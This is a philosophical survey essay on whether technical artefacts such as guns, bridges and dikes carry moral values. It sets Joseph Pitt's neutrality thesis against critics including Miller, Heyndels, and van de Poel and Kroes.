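# Do artefacts carry moral choices? The "guns don't kill people" argument, Latour, Verbeek and the design of persuasive technology

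## The slogan, the question and the basic terms

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of the American gun-rights movement, commonly associated with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' organisation in the United States. Philosophers of technology often use it as an example when they debate the moral standing of the things people make. Some regard a gun, a speed bump or an ultrasound scanner as a neutral instrument that people can use for good or bad ends. Others think such objects play some part in their users' moral choices.

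The phrase seems to have begun as a remark about safety. The earliest printed use that Popik reports in *Guns don't kill people—people kill people* is from May 1959, when the president of the Colt firearms company told the Associated Press that guns should go only to people who knew how to use them safely. In December 1963 a reader of an Omaha newspaper called it a "tiresome refrain" and asked why, by that reasoning, dope or poison should be controlled, since they also do harm only when misused. In July 1968 an advertiser in an Oregon newspaper listed the phrase among the objections to a federal gun bill. According to Popik, the NRA never made it an official slogan. But Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, opens a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) by recalling that he met it in the late 1970s on a bumper sticker issued by the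 NRA. He writes that it "has bedeviled me ever since". *4 Gun Sayings That Are Absolutely True … and 3 That Aren't* (2026), a column in the NRA's own publication NRA Women, endorses the phrase on the ground that guns are "simply tools".

Supporters of gun control answer with "Guns kill people". An essayist in The Massachusetts Review's *Guns Kill People* (2014) defends that version in the narrow sense that the gun is one link in a causal chain from a violent intention, through bullet and wound, to a death. Almost nobody means more than this. DeCosse points out in *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* that no one is saying the gun kills by itself, and that the real dispute is over whether guns have a moral effect on their owners. In *Here's Why the NRA's Favorite Gun Slogan is Complete Baloney*, the gun-control advocate Henigan (2016) argues that the NRA's wording still persuades because its first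 sentence, which looks false on its own, seems to borrow truth from the second, which is plainly true.

Philosophers took up the slogan partly because it is short and well known, and partly because they had little else to quote. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, in their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, call it one of the most powerful expressions of the view that technology is neutral, and add in a note that explicit defences of that view are hard to find. Heyndels (2023) reports the same difficulty. People also disagree about guns in a way that recurs throughout the subject. Andrew Feenberg's *On Guns and other Devices* uses the gun to illustrate two opposite philosophies of technology, one holding that devices merely serve our goals and the other that they have consequences for our values and way of life.

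### Four claims about the gun

People who argue over the slogan tend to run together at least four different claims.

1. *The gun changes what happens.* Take the same quarrel between the same two people, once with a gun within reach and once without. The chance that somebody dies is not the same.
2. *The gun changes what its holder wants or decides.* Someone who would have settled for shouting, or for a punch, comes to want to shoot because shooting is now possible.
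3. *The gun has moral value in itself.* It is a bad thing (or, for someone who prizes self-defence, a good one) even while it lies in a locked cabinet and nobody does anything with it.
4. *The gun shares in agency or responsibility.* When somebody dies, the gun did part of the killing, or part of the blame belongs to it.

These claims need different kinds of support. Whether guns change outcomes is a causal question, which researchers can study by comparing places or times with more and fewer guns. Whether guns change what people want is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer because a rise in deaths could come from new desires or from better means of acting on old ones. Whether a gun has moral value depends on what values are and what kinds of things can have them, so counting deaths can't settle it. The claim about agency similarly depends on what it takes to be an agent.

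A person can accept that guns change what happens and reject everything else on the list. A ladder can make the difference between a burglary and a failed attempt, but the burglar wanted to get in before he fetched it. Nobody thinks the ladder is wicked, and no court would assign it a share of the guilt. Many defenders of the slogan see guns in this way. The column in NRA Women that calls guns simply tools also claims that they have a large effect. It endorses the old saying that Sam Colt made men equal, on the grounds that no other tool does nearly as much to let a small or disabled person resist a strong one. Pitt likewise concedes that people rarely kill with their bare hands, but still concludes that people do the killing. The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), noticed that the NRA's members must grant that the gun adds something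 to the act, though not to the moral state of the person holding it.

Feenberg also discusses the equalising effect, using the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The upper class there learned to kill with the sword from childhood and owed its rule to that skill. Guns threatened the political order because an untrained commoner could use one to kill a samurai, so the government brought them under control. Feenberg concludes from this that technology has a "value bias" built into it. It is easy to move in this way from a claim about what guns make possible to a claim about what guns are, but a defender of the slogan could accept all of the history without taking that step.

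A thing can influence people without being a moral agent. The smell from a bakery, for example, changes what passers-by want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, one can hold that technology is value-laden because it invites some actions and inhibits others, without ascribing moral agency to it. The entry warns that calling technologies "moral agents" is often just an emphatic way of denying that they are neutral, and that it risks confusing three ideas: that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they meet the criteria for agency.

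None of this settles whether a country should restrict guns. The Omaha reader's comparison with poison depends only on the claim about effects. Poison has no intentions, but states control it because of what people can do with it. Someone could also accept all four claims and still oppose a particular law on constitutional grounds.

### The terms

An *artefact* is a thing people make for a purpose, such as a gun, a bridge or an app. The Stanford Encyclopedia excludes byproducts and waste from technical artefacts. Sawdust, for example, is not one because carpenters do not saw in order to get it. Whether works of art count is disputed, but the dispute makes no difference here.

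The *function* of an artefact is what it is for. It depends on both the material and people's intentions. A knife has to be hard and sharp enough to cut, and somebody has to have meant it for cutting. A broken clock is still a clock because its maker meant it to tell the time, and it counts as broken because it fails to do so. Van de Poel and Kroes give the designer's intentions priority over the user's in deciding what kind of artefact a thing is. How one describes a function can matter a great deal. The columnist in NRA Women describes guns as tools that fire a projectile at a fast rate, while a critic might say that a handgun is for shooting people. Both descriptions may fit the same object, but only the critic's mentions anything of moral interest.

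*Value* is the most troublesome word of the set. In everyday use a value is something like safety, honesty or fairness, in the light of which people judge one state of affairs better than another. Philosophers in this debate define it in ways that already lean towards one answer or another:

- For Pitt, a value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. Artefacts endorse nothing and have no motives, so on this definition it is hard to see how one could have a value. Pitt is aware of the danger of winning by definition and tries to argue the point separately.
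- Van de Poel and Kroes treat values as varieties of goodness and tie them to reasons. If a thing is valuable, then people have reasons to respond to it positively, for instance by protecting or admiring it.
- Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), counts as a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He prefers this to Pitt's definition because it leaves open whether a material object can carry a value.

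The debate concerns moral value. Nobody on any side denies that artefacts can perform their functions well or badly, in the sense that a gun that shoots straight is a good gun and a sharp saw is a good saw.

*Moral agency* is the capacity to act in ways that others can judge right or wrong. Philosophers usually take it to require intentions and some freedom. Wittgenstein distinguished between my arm going up and my raising my arm, and on the usual view only the raising is an action. On this view, a gun going off is like the arm going up. Much of the argument about whether technologies are agents is about whether to keep these requirements or loosen them, for example by counting anything that makes a difference to the outcome as an agent.

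To have *responsibility* for an outcome is to be answerable for it, and so open to fair praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three conditions that philosophers commonly set for holding an individual responsible: the person was free to act otherwise, knew enough about what would follow, and causally contributed to the outcome. An ordinary murderer meets all three conditions, while the gun meets only the causal one. The gun's designer and seller fall somewhere in between, and their responsibility is much harder to settle than the gun's.

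The *neutrality thesis* is the claim that artefacts have no moral value in themselves and that only their making and use can be good or bad. Pitt's version is that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". Van de Poel and Kroes, who reject the thesis, state it more strongly, as the claim that technical artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, because they want to know whether designers can deliberately put values into things. One counterexample would refute this stronger version, even if most artefacts were neutral. Both versions deny only that artefacts have moral value. They are consistent with the view that guns affect who dies, and neither by itself rules out that holding a gun changes what a person wants.

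### Whether "neutral" is the right word

According to an older view, both slogans start from a mistake. As Kroes and Verbeek describe it in their introduction, traditional ethical thinking allows moral judgement only of agents and their acts. We can judge the act of making, selling or firing a gun, and the person who does it, but not the gun itself. On this view, calling a gun evil or a speed bump good is a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is.

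Calling guns "neutral" is also a problem for the NRA's defenders. A referee can be neutral because a referee can also be biased. Calling a gun neutral similarly implies that it can be judged morally, which the traditional view denies. People can use a gun for good or bad purposes, but that does not make the gun itself good, bad or neutral. A person may therefore deny that guns have moral value either because they think guns are morally neutral or because they think moral judgements do not apply to guns at all. These two reasons are easy to confuse because both lead to the same practical advice, which is to look at what people do.

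Kroes and Verbeek describe two main ways to bring artefacts within the reach of moral judgement. The first is to argue that artefacts act, or are agents, in a sense close enough to the human one. They regard this proposal as revolutionary because the Enlightenment moved the source of morality from God to human beings, and this would move it again, to material things. The second is to argue that artefacts carry values without being agents. This looks less radical, but it still requires an account of how a lump of metal could carry a value. One possible answer is that human purposes are part of what makes an artefact the artefact it is, so it is never only a lump of metal.

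### How the debate developed

The modern argument goes back to 1980, when the American political theorist Langdon Winner maintained that artefacts have politics, citing the low bridges over Long Island's parkways as an example. Latour and Madeleine Akrich, two sociologists in Paris, supplied much of its vocabulary in the early 1990s. Akrich introduced the word "script" in 1992 for what an artefact prompts or requires its user to do. Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, published the same year, is about the part that everyday devices play in social life. His *On Technical Mediation* followed in 1994, and he later reworked it for a book.

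Dutch philosophers then took the discussion in a practical direction. In 1995 Hans Achterhuis proposed that people should moralise their devices as well as one another, that is, design them so that users behave better. Peter-Paul Verbeek developed a general theory of how technologies shape perception and action in *What Things Do*, which appeared in English in 2005, and extended it to ethics in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). The 2014 collection that he edited with Kroes contains essays from the rival camps, including Pitt's defence of neutrality and van de Poel and Kroes's attack on it.

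Since 2020, the neutrality thesis has again been central to the debate. Miller answered Pitt point by point in 2021. Reid's *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022) is a book-length argument against the slogan. Luciano Floridi, in an essay for OEB Insights, proposed that technologies that look neutral carry opposing values. Costa and Andrade (2024) still rank the question among the most enduring in the field. Most philosophers of technology now reject neutrality, but Miller observes that the view remains common among the general public and technology developers. He suspects this is partly because nobody had yet given Pitt a satisfactory reply.

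## The case that artefacts are morally neutral

Philosophers who attack the neutrality thesis nearly always target Joseph Pitt's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call it the most coherent defence they know of but conclude that it fails thoroughly.

Pitt starts from a dilemma. If only people can have values, then artefacts are neutral by definition. If artefacts take on the values of the people who make them, then every artefact is value-laden. We learn nothing from either conclusion. Pitt wants to say something more interesting, though he ends up closer to the second option than the name of his thesis suggests.

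### What Pitt means by a value

Pitt complains that philosophers constantly talk about values but rarely define them. One of the few definitions he found, on a Boy Scouts web page, describes values as the things that really matter to us. He defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Unlike a goal, which is finished once somebody reaches it, a value continues to direct what people do, he says. Someone who values honesty doesn't stop valuing it by telling the truth once, or by telling a lie.

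Values also have an order of importance, which can change with circumstances. In Pitt's example, a dying woman asks her grandson to promise to marry Sally, a neighbour. He is already engaged to someone else, but he promises because his grandmother's happiness matters more to him then than honesty. If she had been healthy, he would have told her the truth.

Pitt calls the definition pragmatist because it ties values to conduct. He judges whether people hold a value by what they do, so in his view people who say they want to end poverty but do nothing about it are only talking.

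### Whose value, and where is it?

Some people at Virginia Tech, Pitt's university, say that its football stadium stands for a value, and Pitt asks whose value it is. The president, the alumni and the students may prize the prestige of a winning team. People who are proud of the university may see the stadium as a symbol of everything good about it, and a player may see a professional career and a lot of money. People hold these values and the stadium may symbolise them, but Pitt denies that this puts them in the stadium.

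Pitt then takes Winner's example of the Long Island overpasses, which Robert Moses supposedly had built low to keep buses, and so poorer people, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt is willing to suppose that Moses wanted this. He imagines asking someone to point to the value in the drawings of a bridge. They might point to the arrow that gives its height, but the drawings also give many other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no reason to call the height a prejudice and the depth just engineering. He doesn't find the value in the bridge itself either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement there, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

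Pitt concludes that talk of embodied values is a metaphor. He had made a similar complaint about Davis Baird's claim that spectrometers embody knowledge. Pitt said he could examine the machine and see how it worked, but he couldn't see any knowledge. To the objection that artefacts have a special technological kind of value, Pitt replies that this is a different claim from the one about Moses, whose values were supposed to be human, and that nobody has said what a technological value would look like.

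### Too many decisions

Pitt concedes a good deal to his opponents in the part of the chapter he takes most seriously. He thinks that choosing one thing over another always involves values, even when the choice is purely technical. He takes this idea from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as scientists. On Pitt's reading, a scientist who prefers a testable hypothesis to an untestable one is acting on a value.

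Suppose a company sees a call for proposals to build a "whatsit". The customer specifies what it has to do, how much it may weigh, what compartment it must fit into and what it may cost. Managers decide to bid, and the design team argues over proposals, making and remaking decisions. Other people then accept the design, usually with changes, and others produce and market it. If values pass from decisions into objects, the whatsit has a great many, but Pitt doubts that anyone could tell them apart and thinks one should probably shrug and say "so what?"

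His other example is the F-16 fighter jet, which is fast, manoeuvres beautifully and delights the crowd when it flies over Virginia Tech's home football games. It can also be used to kill. Both its design and the way it is used result from people's decisions.

At the end of the chapter Pitt separates three versions of the neutrality thesis:

1. Artefacts have no values embedded in them.
2. Even if we could make sense of artefacts embodying human values, so many values would be involved that saying so tells us nothing significant.
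3. We don't know whether artefacts have values embedded in them, because we don't know what values look like.

He calls the flat denial a very strong claim. He says he has explored the claim of ignorance a little and has mainly defended the claim about too many values. This position is milder than the one his critics usually attack. Someone who holds it could accept that an artefact embodies values and still find that uninteresting.

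Although he is the slogan's best-known philosophical defender, his verdict on it is also fairly mild. He says "Guns don't kill, people kill" is hard to agree or disagree with because it forces a false choice between the gun and the person. He would rather say that people kill using guns, knives, cars, poison, voodoo dolls and so on, though he still ends with "The culprit is people."

### The argument in two premises

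Miller condenses the chapter into a short argument:

- *Premise 1.* If artefacts embody values in a non-trivial sense, those values must be empirically identifiable from the artefacts.
- *Premise 2.* Values are not empirically identifiable from artefacts.
- *Conclusion.* Artefacts embody no values, or embody them only trivially.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the values aren't trivial. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, leaves out the last clause of the conclusion to test the stronger claim that artefacts cannot embody values at all. The argument is cleaner without that clause, but it is the part Pitt says he mainly defends. The two premises cover the blueprint and the bricks but almost nothing about the whatsit, which comes in only with the word "trivially".

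### Must embodied values be identifiable?

Pitt never argues for the first premise, but Miller suggests two reasons he might have had. One is that pragmatists think a distinction is pointless unless drawing it makes some difference to people's lives, and a value that nobody could detect seems to make no difference. The other is that if values move people to act, people must presumably be able to recognise them.

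Miller isn't convinced by either. A value can be present even if nobody can tell that it is. Values don't have to motivate anyone either, since Miller can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. As a counterexample to the premise, Miller describes a blind woman who values excellence in archery and collects memorabilia of great archers, but can't recognise a good archer when she meets one. The archer still embodies excellence. Miller adds that values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. Someone who sits on a city bench with bars between the seats may never notice that the bars keep homeless people from lying on it.

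Heyndels thinks neither example refutes the premise, which requires that someone can identify the value empirically, not necessarily by sight. A blind enthusiast could learn a lot from how an archer talks, how steady the archer's body is while drawing the bow, or how long each shot takes. Even if she couldn't, other people could. Similarly, someone who can't program can't tell from the code whether Twitter's algorithm boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer can find out. As for the bench, people who overlook its value could still identify it if they looked into it. Miller says much the same a page later, allowing that designers and historians may spot what users miss.

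These replies seem right. To refute the premise by example, a critic would need an artefact with a moral value that nobody could identify by any empirical means, and it's hard to see how the critic could convince anyone that the value was there. But the lack of a counterexample is a weak reason to believe the premise, and Heyndels says that the reply to Miller is not a defence of it. Pitt doesn't say who has to be able to identify the value, or by what methods. The replies also don't answer Miller's more general complaint that Pitt moves from "we can't find it" to "it isn't there".

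Costa and Andrade object to the premise for a different reason. They argue that a moral judgement can be true or false even if there is no moral property that the senses or the sciences could detect. They think weapons of mass destruction are wrong in themselves because of the purpose they serve, and that we can say this without first finding a value in the warhead. Pitt could answer that they are then judging the purpose, and that purposes belong to people.

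### Can anyone find a value in an artefact?

The second premise has more serious problems, starting with Pitt's definition. Partway through the chapter, he admits that it already makes values something people have and artefacts don't, and he postpones defending it. He later gives an account of decision-making, but this uses the definition more than it supports it.

Miller therefore accuses Pitt of begging the question, and Costa and Andrade agree. Heyndels agrees too, but points out that the charge counts against the second premise, although Miller raised it in discussing the first. Heyndels also thinks the definition picks out the wrong thing, because fairness, loyalty and autonomy are things that people endorse, not the act of endorsing them. Someone who asks whether a bench or a bridge goes against fairness isn't asking whether it has an attitude.

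Costa and Andrade add that the definition is circular, since a state of affairs can be "preferred" only if somebody has already ranked it by what they value. This objection seems weaker, because Pitt describes himself as a follower of Hume in moral matters and could reply that preferring some things to others has no further explanation.

Dropping the definition removes one reason for thinking that artefacts can't embody values, but it doesn't show that they do. One can still ask how anybody would find fairness or safety in a piece of engineering. Miller answers that people often do. The designers of one computer-game environment for teaching girls to program wrote autonomy and gender equity into their design documents as guiding values. Anyone can recognise the value of safety in a "danger" sign. Pitt might object that studying documents and working out purposes is not observation, but Miller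 replies that scientific observation needs interpretation too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report that water drops behave oddly near charged plates.

Miller also replies to the point about the stadium. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share the belief that it is, yet its worth is an objective fact even if one person disagrees. A cross in a church can likewise have a religious meaning that doesn't depend on each visitor's private reading. Physical features also limit what people can plausibly see in an object. A university that didn't care about football would have built something smaller, and people couldn't plausibly interpret a dozen dingy bleachers in every possible way.

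Heyndels doubts that any of this would persuade a defender of neutrality, who can say that the message on the danger sign is separate from the painted metal. Miller anticipates this reply and argues that a message needs some material to carry it, and that a sign doesn't embody safety if nobody can read it or if it flashes so much that it distracts drivers from the hazard. Heyndels thinks the defender can grant that too, and still hold that the metal is neutral whatever people read on it, even though only certain pieces of metal will work as a danger sign.

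### Physical and functional description

According to Heyndels, the real mistake is to treat an artefact as only a physical object. Pitt asks for the colour, height and weight of a value, but physical descriptions don't include values, so he could not have found one this way.

The same search would miss other things that nobody doubts, such as malfunctions. If the head flew off a hammer, a physicist could describe the wood, the steel and the path of the head in full without mentioning that anything had gone wrong, since the wood and steel behaved as they always do. To say that the hammer malfunctioned, one has to say what it was for. Heyndels takes from Peter Kroes the idea of a "logical gap" between physical and functional descriptions, since only a functional description allows for good and bad hammers. For this reason, Kroes and Anthonie Meijers say that artefacts have a dual nature, as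 physical structures and as things with functions that refer to human intentions.

This turns Pitt's blueprint test against him. Nobody can point to the overpass's function on the drawing, just as nobody can point to the prejudice, because the drawing gives only the height and other dimensions. Yet an engineer can work out from it that the overpass is for carrying one road across another. Pitt's own whatsit is an even better example, because the customer describes it by what it is supposed to do before anyone has built it, when it has no colour or weight.

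Heyndels admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone might yet show how to translate talk of functions into physics. But the burden of proof now lies with whoever wants to try, because engineers routinely describe artefacts by their functions, and biologists and historians have established ways of finding out what things are for.

The step from function to moral value is harder. Malfunction shows that artefacts are subject to norms of some kind, but a gun that jams isn't morally bad. Heyndels argues that an artefact's intended function depends on what somebody wanted, and that other people can approve or disapprove of that, so whoever identifies the function can identify a moral value too. Pitt could accept all of this except the conclusion. He already allows that Moses's desires may have "put certain structures in place", but he denies that the structures then have Moses's values.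 Costa and Andrade find Heyndels's case compelling but doubt that Pitt would accept it, and they try to argue in a way that doesn't depend on it.

Heyndels has therefore answered Pitt's argument for the second premise, which was that values have no colour or weight. Showing that the premise is false would also require explaining how a function can carry a moral value, without just redescribing the designer's morals.

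### Are the values trivial?

A critic who refuted the second premise would still have to answer Pitt's whatsit example. Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt counts irrelevant motives. An engineer may work on the whatsit for money, out of curiosity or to impress a colleague, but only its function, and none of these motives, has a bearing on what kind of thing it is. They also distinguish function from use. A chair is still for sitting on when someone throws it at a person or pulls it out for a dinner companion as part of a seduction. So there is a principled way to pick out some of the purposes behind an artefact and ignore the rest. Judges do something similar when they say what a statute is for, even though hundreds of legislators may have voted for it for different reasons.

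This is a good reply to the claim that any selection must be arbitrary, but it doesn't deal with all of Pitt's examples. We can't tell from a stadium's function, which is to seat people at football games, whether it stands for prestige or for somebody's career. The function of an F-16 is clear enough, but people who agree about it can still disagree about whether a fighter plane is a good thing to have.

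Miller's answer to people who shrug off the issue is that artefacts last. A bridge built to serve a prejudice goes on blocking buses even after people abandon the prejudice. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Old software is hard to replace because the people who understood it have left. Miller notes that, as of 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

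These examples give people a reason to care about what designers decide, and "so what?" is a poor response to them. But they don't show where the values are. A defender of neutrality can describe the subway as a lasting effect of decisions that ignored disabled passengers, and deplore those decisions as strongly as Miller does.

### Pitt's other statements and a recent defence

Pitt had held this view for years. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he objected to a book's claim that the contraceptive pill has norms built into it. The claim rested on the pill's having given women control over childbearing and so changed the balance of power between the sexes. Pitt welcomed those effects, but according to him, a Catholic researcher had developed the pill to regularise the cycles of women who were having trouble conceiving, so that they could have more children. If the pill embodied anyone's norms,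 they would be those of a male-dominated tradition, which is surely not what the book was meant to show. Pitt suggested that to understand the pill's moral side, we should ask a woman why she chose to use it.

This may be his best example, because the question "whose value?" has a definite answer here, and that answer counts against theories based on the intentions of an artefact's first designer. It doesn't count against a theory based on what the artefact makes possible, and Pitt himself agreed that new artefacts open up new possibilities for action. He even agreed that they have "normative significance", provided one adds that the significance comes from how people choose to view and use them.

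Pitt returned to the subject in a short chapter called "Value-Free Technology?", which appears in *Technology Ethics* (Robson and Tsou 2023) directly before a chapter by David Morrow that takes the opposite side. By then the standard example had changed from bridges to software. Costa and Andrade report that Pitt discussed face-recognition programs that struggled to identify Black people, and traced the bias to the programmers and to the data and instructions they supplied. They reply that such a program can be unfair even if nobody involved in making it was biased. Pitt could perhaps trace the unfairness to other people, such as those who assembled the data. But tracing a bias to people doesn't show that the program itself is unbiased, since it will go on failing to recognise the same faces after its programmers have changed their minds or left the company.

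Neutrality still has defenders. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare Pitt's later chapter with Morrow's and prefer Pitt's. They find that it relies on the same two supports as his 2014 argument, a demand that values be empirically detectable and a definition of value that excludes purely technical features. Morrow shows how design influences behaviour, they say, but doesn't establish that technologies have values of their own. This is reasonable, since an effect on behaviour is not in itself a value. They also praise Pitt for placing responsibility on users, societies and institutions, which they think makes his view more useful in practice, but that could be so even if the neutrality thesis were false. Their defence also has the weaknesses of both supports. They cite Miller's paper but not Heyndels's, whose objection about function is the one that a defender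 of the detectability test most needs to answer.

### What survives

No good argument now supports the claim that artefacts cannot embody values, though it might still be true. A defender could fall back on a weaker position, mentioned by Heyndels, that artefacts do embody values but always conflicting ones, which cancel each other out. It isn't clear that anyone could weigh these values against each other, or why they should always cancel out exactly.

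Pitt's claim that values come from people has held up much better. Heyndels, who rejects the neutrality thesis, also says that any moral values in artefacts derive from what people intended or culpably failed to notice, and that responsibility lies with people. The remaining disagreement is over whether an artefact that results from those intentions and failures can itself be good or bad.

Miller thinks the question of neutrality matters in practice. If a death camp were neutral, an engineer asked to build one would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones, and we don't think anyone should do that. But neutrality probably doesn't commit anyone to this weighing. Pitt's thesis is about objects, so he can still say that designing a death camp is an evil act, whatever other uses the building might have.

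His questions about the stadium and the overpass are also still worth asking. Someone who says that a device embodies a value should be able to say which value, how it got there and what would count as evidence that it isn't there. Confident answers to these questions can easily be wrong, as the example of the pill shows.

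## The case that artefacts can embody values

The low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which Pitt discussed, are the standard example of artefacts with values of their own. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that we can judge machines and structures by how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as by their efficiency and side effects. About two hundred of the overpasses were unusually low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, specified them that way to discourage buses, on which poor and black New Yorkers depended. Winner relied on a biography by Robert Caro for his account of Moses's motives.

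In 1999 the German sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined the story. According to the Washington Post article *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*, he called Moses a "structural racist" but argued that all parkways of the time had low bridges. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, counted the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, replied that they had misread him and that he had never set out to disprove Winner's account. It is still unclear whether Moses had other reasons for the height and whether people could have reached the beaches by public transport anyway.

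The philosophical point can hold even if the history is wrong. One counterexample would refute the strong version of the neutrality thesis, and Heyndels points out that it only has to be possible. Somebody could build low bridges to keep black people off a beach, and the bridges could work. Pitt granted the story about Moses for the sake of argument, so the dispute doesn't depend on whether it is true. Pitt's critics need to explain why the racism would belong to the bridge itself, and they have given several different explanations.

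### Why a dike and not a knife

In their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, van de Poel and Kroes begin with two distinctions. A thing has *final* value if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is useful for getting something else. A value is *intrinsic* if it depends only on the thing's own properties, and *extrinsic* if it depends on the thing's relations to other things or people. The philosopher G. E. Moore treated final and intrinsic value as going together, but a thing can have final value that is extrinsic. For example, someone may treasure a wedding ring for its own sake, but only because it was her mother's.

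Of these values, the neutrality thesis is probably about extrinsic final value. Instrumental value is an unlikely candidate because everyone agrees that knives are useful. Van de Poel and Kroes even doubt that usefulness is a real value, because a sharp knife gives me a reason to use it only if I already have a reason to cut something. Intrinsic value doesn't fit either, because what a knife is for depends on people, and hardly anyone thinks the steel alone has moral value. Van de Poel and Kroes also require the value to come from properties that somebody designed. The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have historical value for its own sake, but nobody designed that value into it.

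Van de Poel and Kroes's main example is a sea dike, which keeps out the sea and so protects the people who live behind it. Engineers' requirements and legal norms for dikes start from those people's safety, so van de Poel and Kroes think we can hardly separate a dike's function from the value it serves. A knife's function, by contrast, is cutting. Cutting bread may help to keep somebody alive, but survival is not part of the knife's function. Similarly, they say that protecting paintings is not part of a hygrometer's function, even though museums use hygrometers for that purpose.

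Engineers can also design an artefact for a value that isn't part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to produce chemicals, for example, but engineers can also design it to be safe. The Long Island bridges are a similar case, since blocking the buses would be an intended side effect of the overpasses, not their function. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore propose that an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and have that potential *because* people designed the artefact to contribute to it.

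On this account, a designer's intention isn't enough unless the artefact has the capacity to fulfil it. If Moses had mistakenly built his bridges high enough for buses to pass under, we would have no reason to condemn the bridges, though we would still condemn Moses. Similarly, we may cherish pacemakers because engineers designed them to save lives, but we wouldn't if they were so badly made that they tended to kill people.

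The proposal leads them to separate three kinds of value:

- *Intended value* is what the designers hope to achieve.
- *Embodied value* is what they succeed in designing into the thing.
- *Realised value* is what comes about when people use it.

A speed bump on a racing track, where drivers try to take it as fast as they can, still embodies traffic safety but doesn't realise it. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest finding out what values an artefact embodies by looking at what happens when people use it properly. They admit that proper use can have different results in different places, and that designers could cheat by prescribing a use that nobody will follow.

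The pacemaker is Van de Poel and Kroes's best argument, because it shows that we judge a thing partly by what it can do and not just by what its makers wanted. The contrast between the dike and the knife is weaker. One could say that a dike is for holding back water, which happens to be good for safety, just as a knife is for cutting, which happens to be good for eating. The legal norms are some evidence for their description of the dike, but the contrast still depends a lot on how each function is worded. It is also odd to call the dike's value final, since people want the dike because it keeps them dry, whereas they treasure the ring for its own sake. Van de Poel and Kroes define embodied value as a potential to realise a value, and a defender of neutrality might reply that this is just usefulness plus a design history.

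### Working back from the object

Miller's criterion doesn't mention what the designers had in mind. It has three conditions:

1. The artefact has a value-laden function.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. There is no other reasonable justification for those features.

If all three hold, Miller thinks we may say the artefact embodies the value. This gives an answer to Pitt's question about the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. The depth has an ordinary engineering justification, and in Winner's account the height has none. Joerges's point about the other parkways is therefore important, because if engineers at the time had ordinary reasons for building low bridges, the criterion doesn't apply to Moses's bridges.

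The third condition is also easy to get around. The bars that keep homeless people from lying on a city bench also help old people stand up, so a council that wanted to drive the homeless away could install the bars and say they were for the elderly. Miller offers the criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so the bench might still embody hostility to the homeless, but we can't use the criterion to determine whether it does.

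Miller concedes that some of his own examples fall outside the criterion. In a 2009 video, an HP camera follows a white woman's face as she moves but not a black man's. Early colour film captured pale skin better than dark skin, and photo laboratories calibrated their prints against a card showing a white woman. Presumably nobody intended these technologies to work worse for black people. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'* (Allchin, 2000), a review of an earlier book by Pitt, makes a similar point about right-handed scissors and buildings that disabled people can't enter. Such things favour some users over others, whatever their makers intended.

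Heyndels accommodates these cases by distinguishing several kinds of function. An *aetiological* function helps to explain why a thing exists. Light switches exist because they turn lights on and off. A *system* function is whatever a thing contributes to some larger system, as a battery contributes to a car. Either kind can be intended or unintended, and the intention can be the designer's or a later user's. By most accounts Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that. A totem pole may hold a tribe together, and the tribe may keep it partly for that reason, even if no member has ever thought of it that way. A camera that can't follow dark-skinned faces contributes to social inequality although nobody intended it to.

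For Heyndels, the clearest cases are artefacts mostly used for the purpose their designers intended, such as dikes and gas chambers. If the designers had a bad purpose but most users have a good one, the artefact can come to embody a different value. Heyndels is more tentative about unintended harm, but suggests that artefacts that add to social inequality go against the value of fairness.

But almost anything can have a system function. Heyndels admits that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the owner's family, sports club and employer, and to the global economy. Most products in an unequal society therefore probably contribute something to inequality, but they can't all be unfair in any interesting sense. Heyndels doesn't say how large or how direct the contribution has to be. The camera is an easy case because the fault is in how it works. It is much harder to say whether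 an ordinary camera is unfair because only rich people can afford it.

### What an artefact lets people do

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, bases his definition on *affordances* and leaves out both functions and intentions. An affordance is an action that an artefact makes possible for a particular user in particular circumstances. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, gives the example of a desk, which affords writing to an adult human and shelter to an animal.

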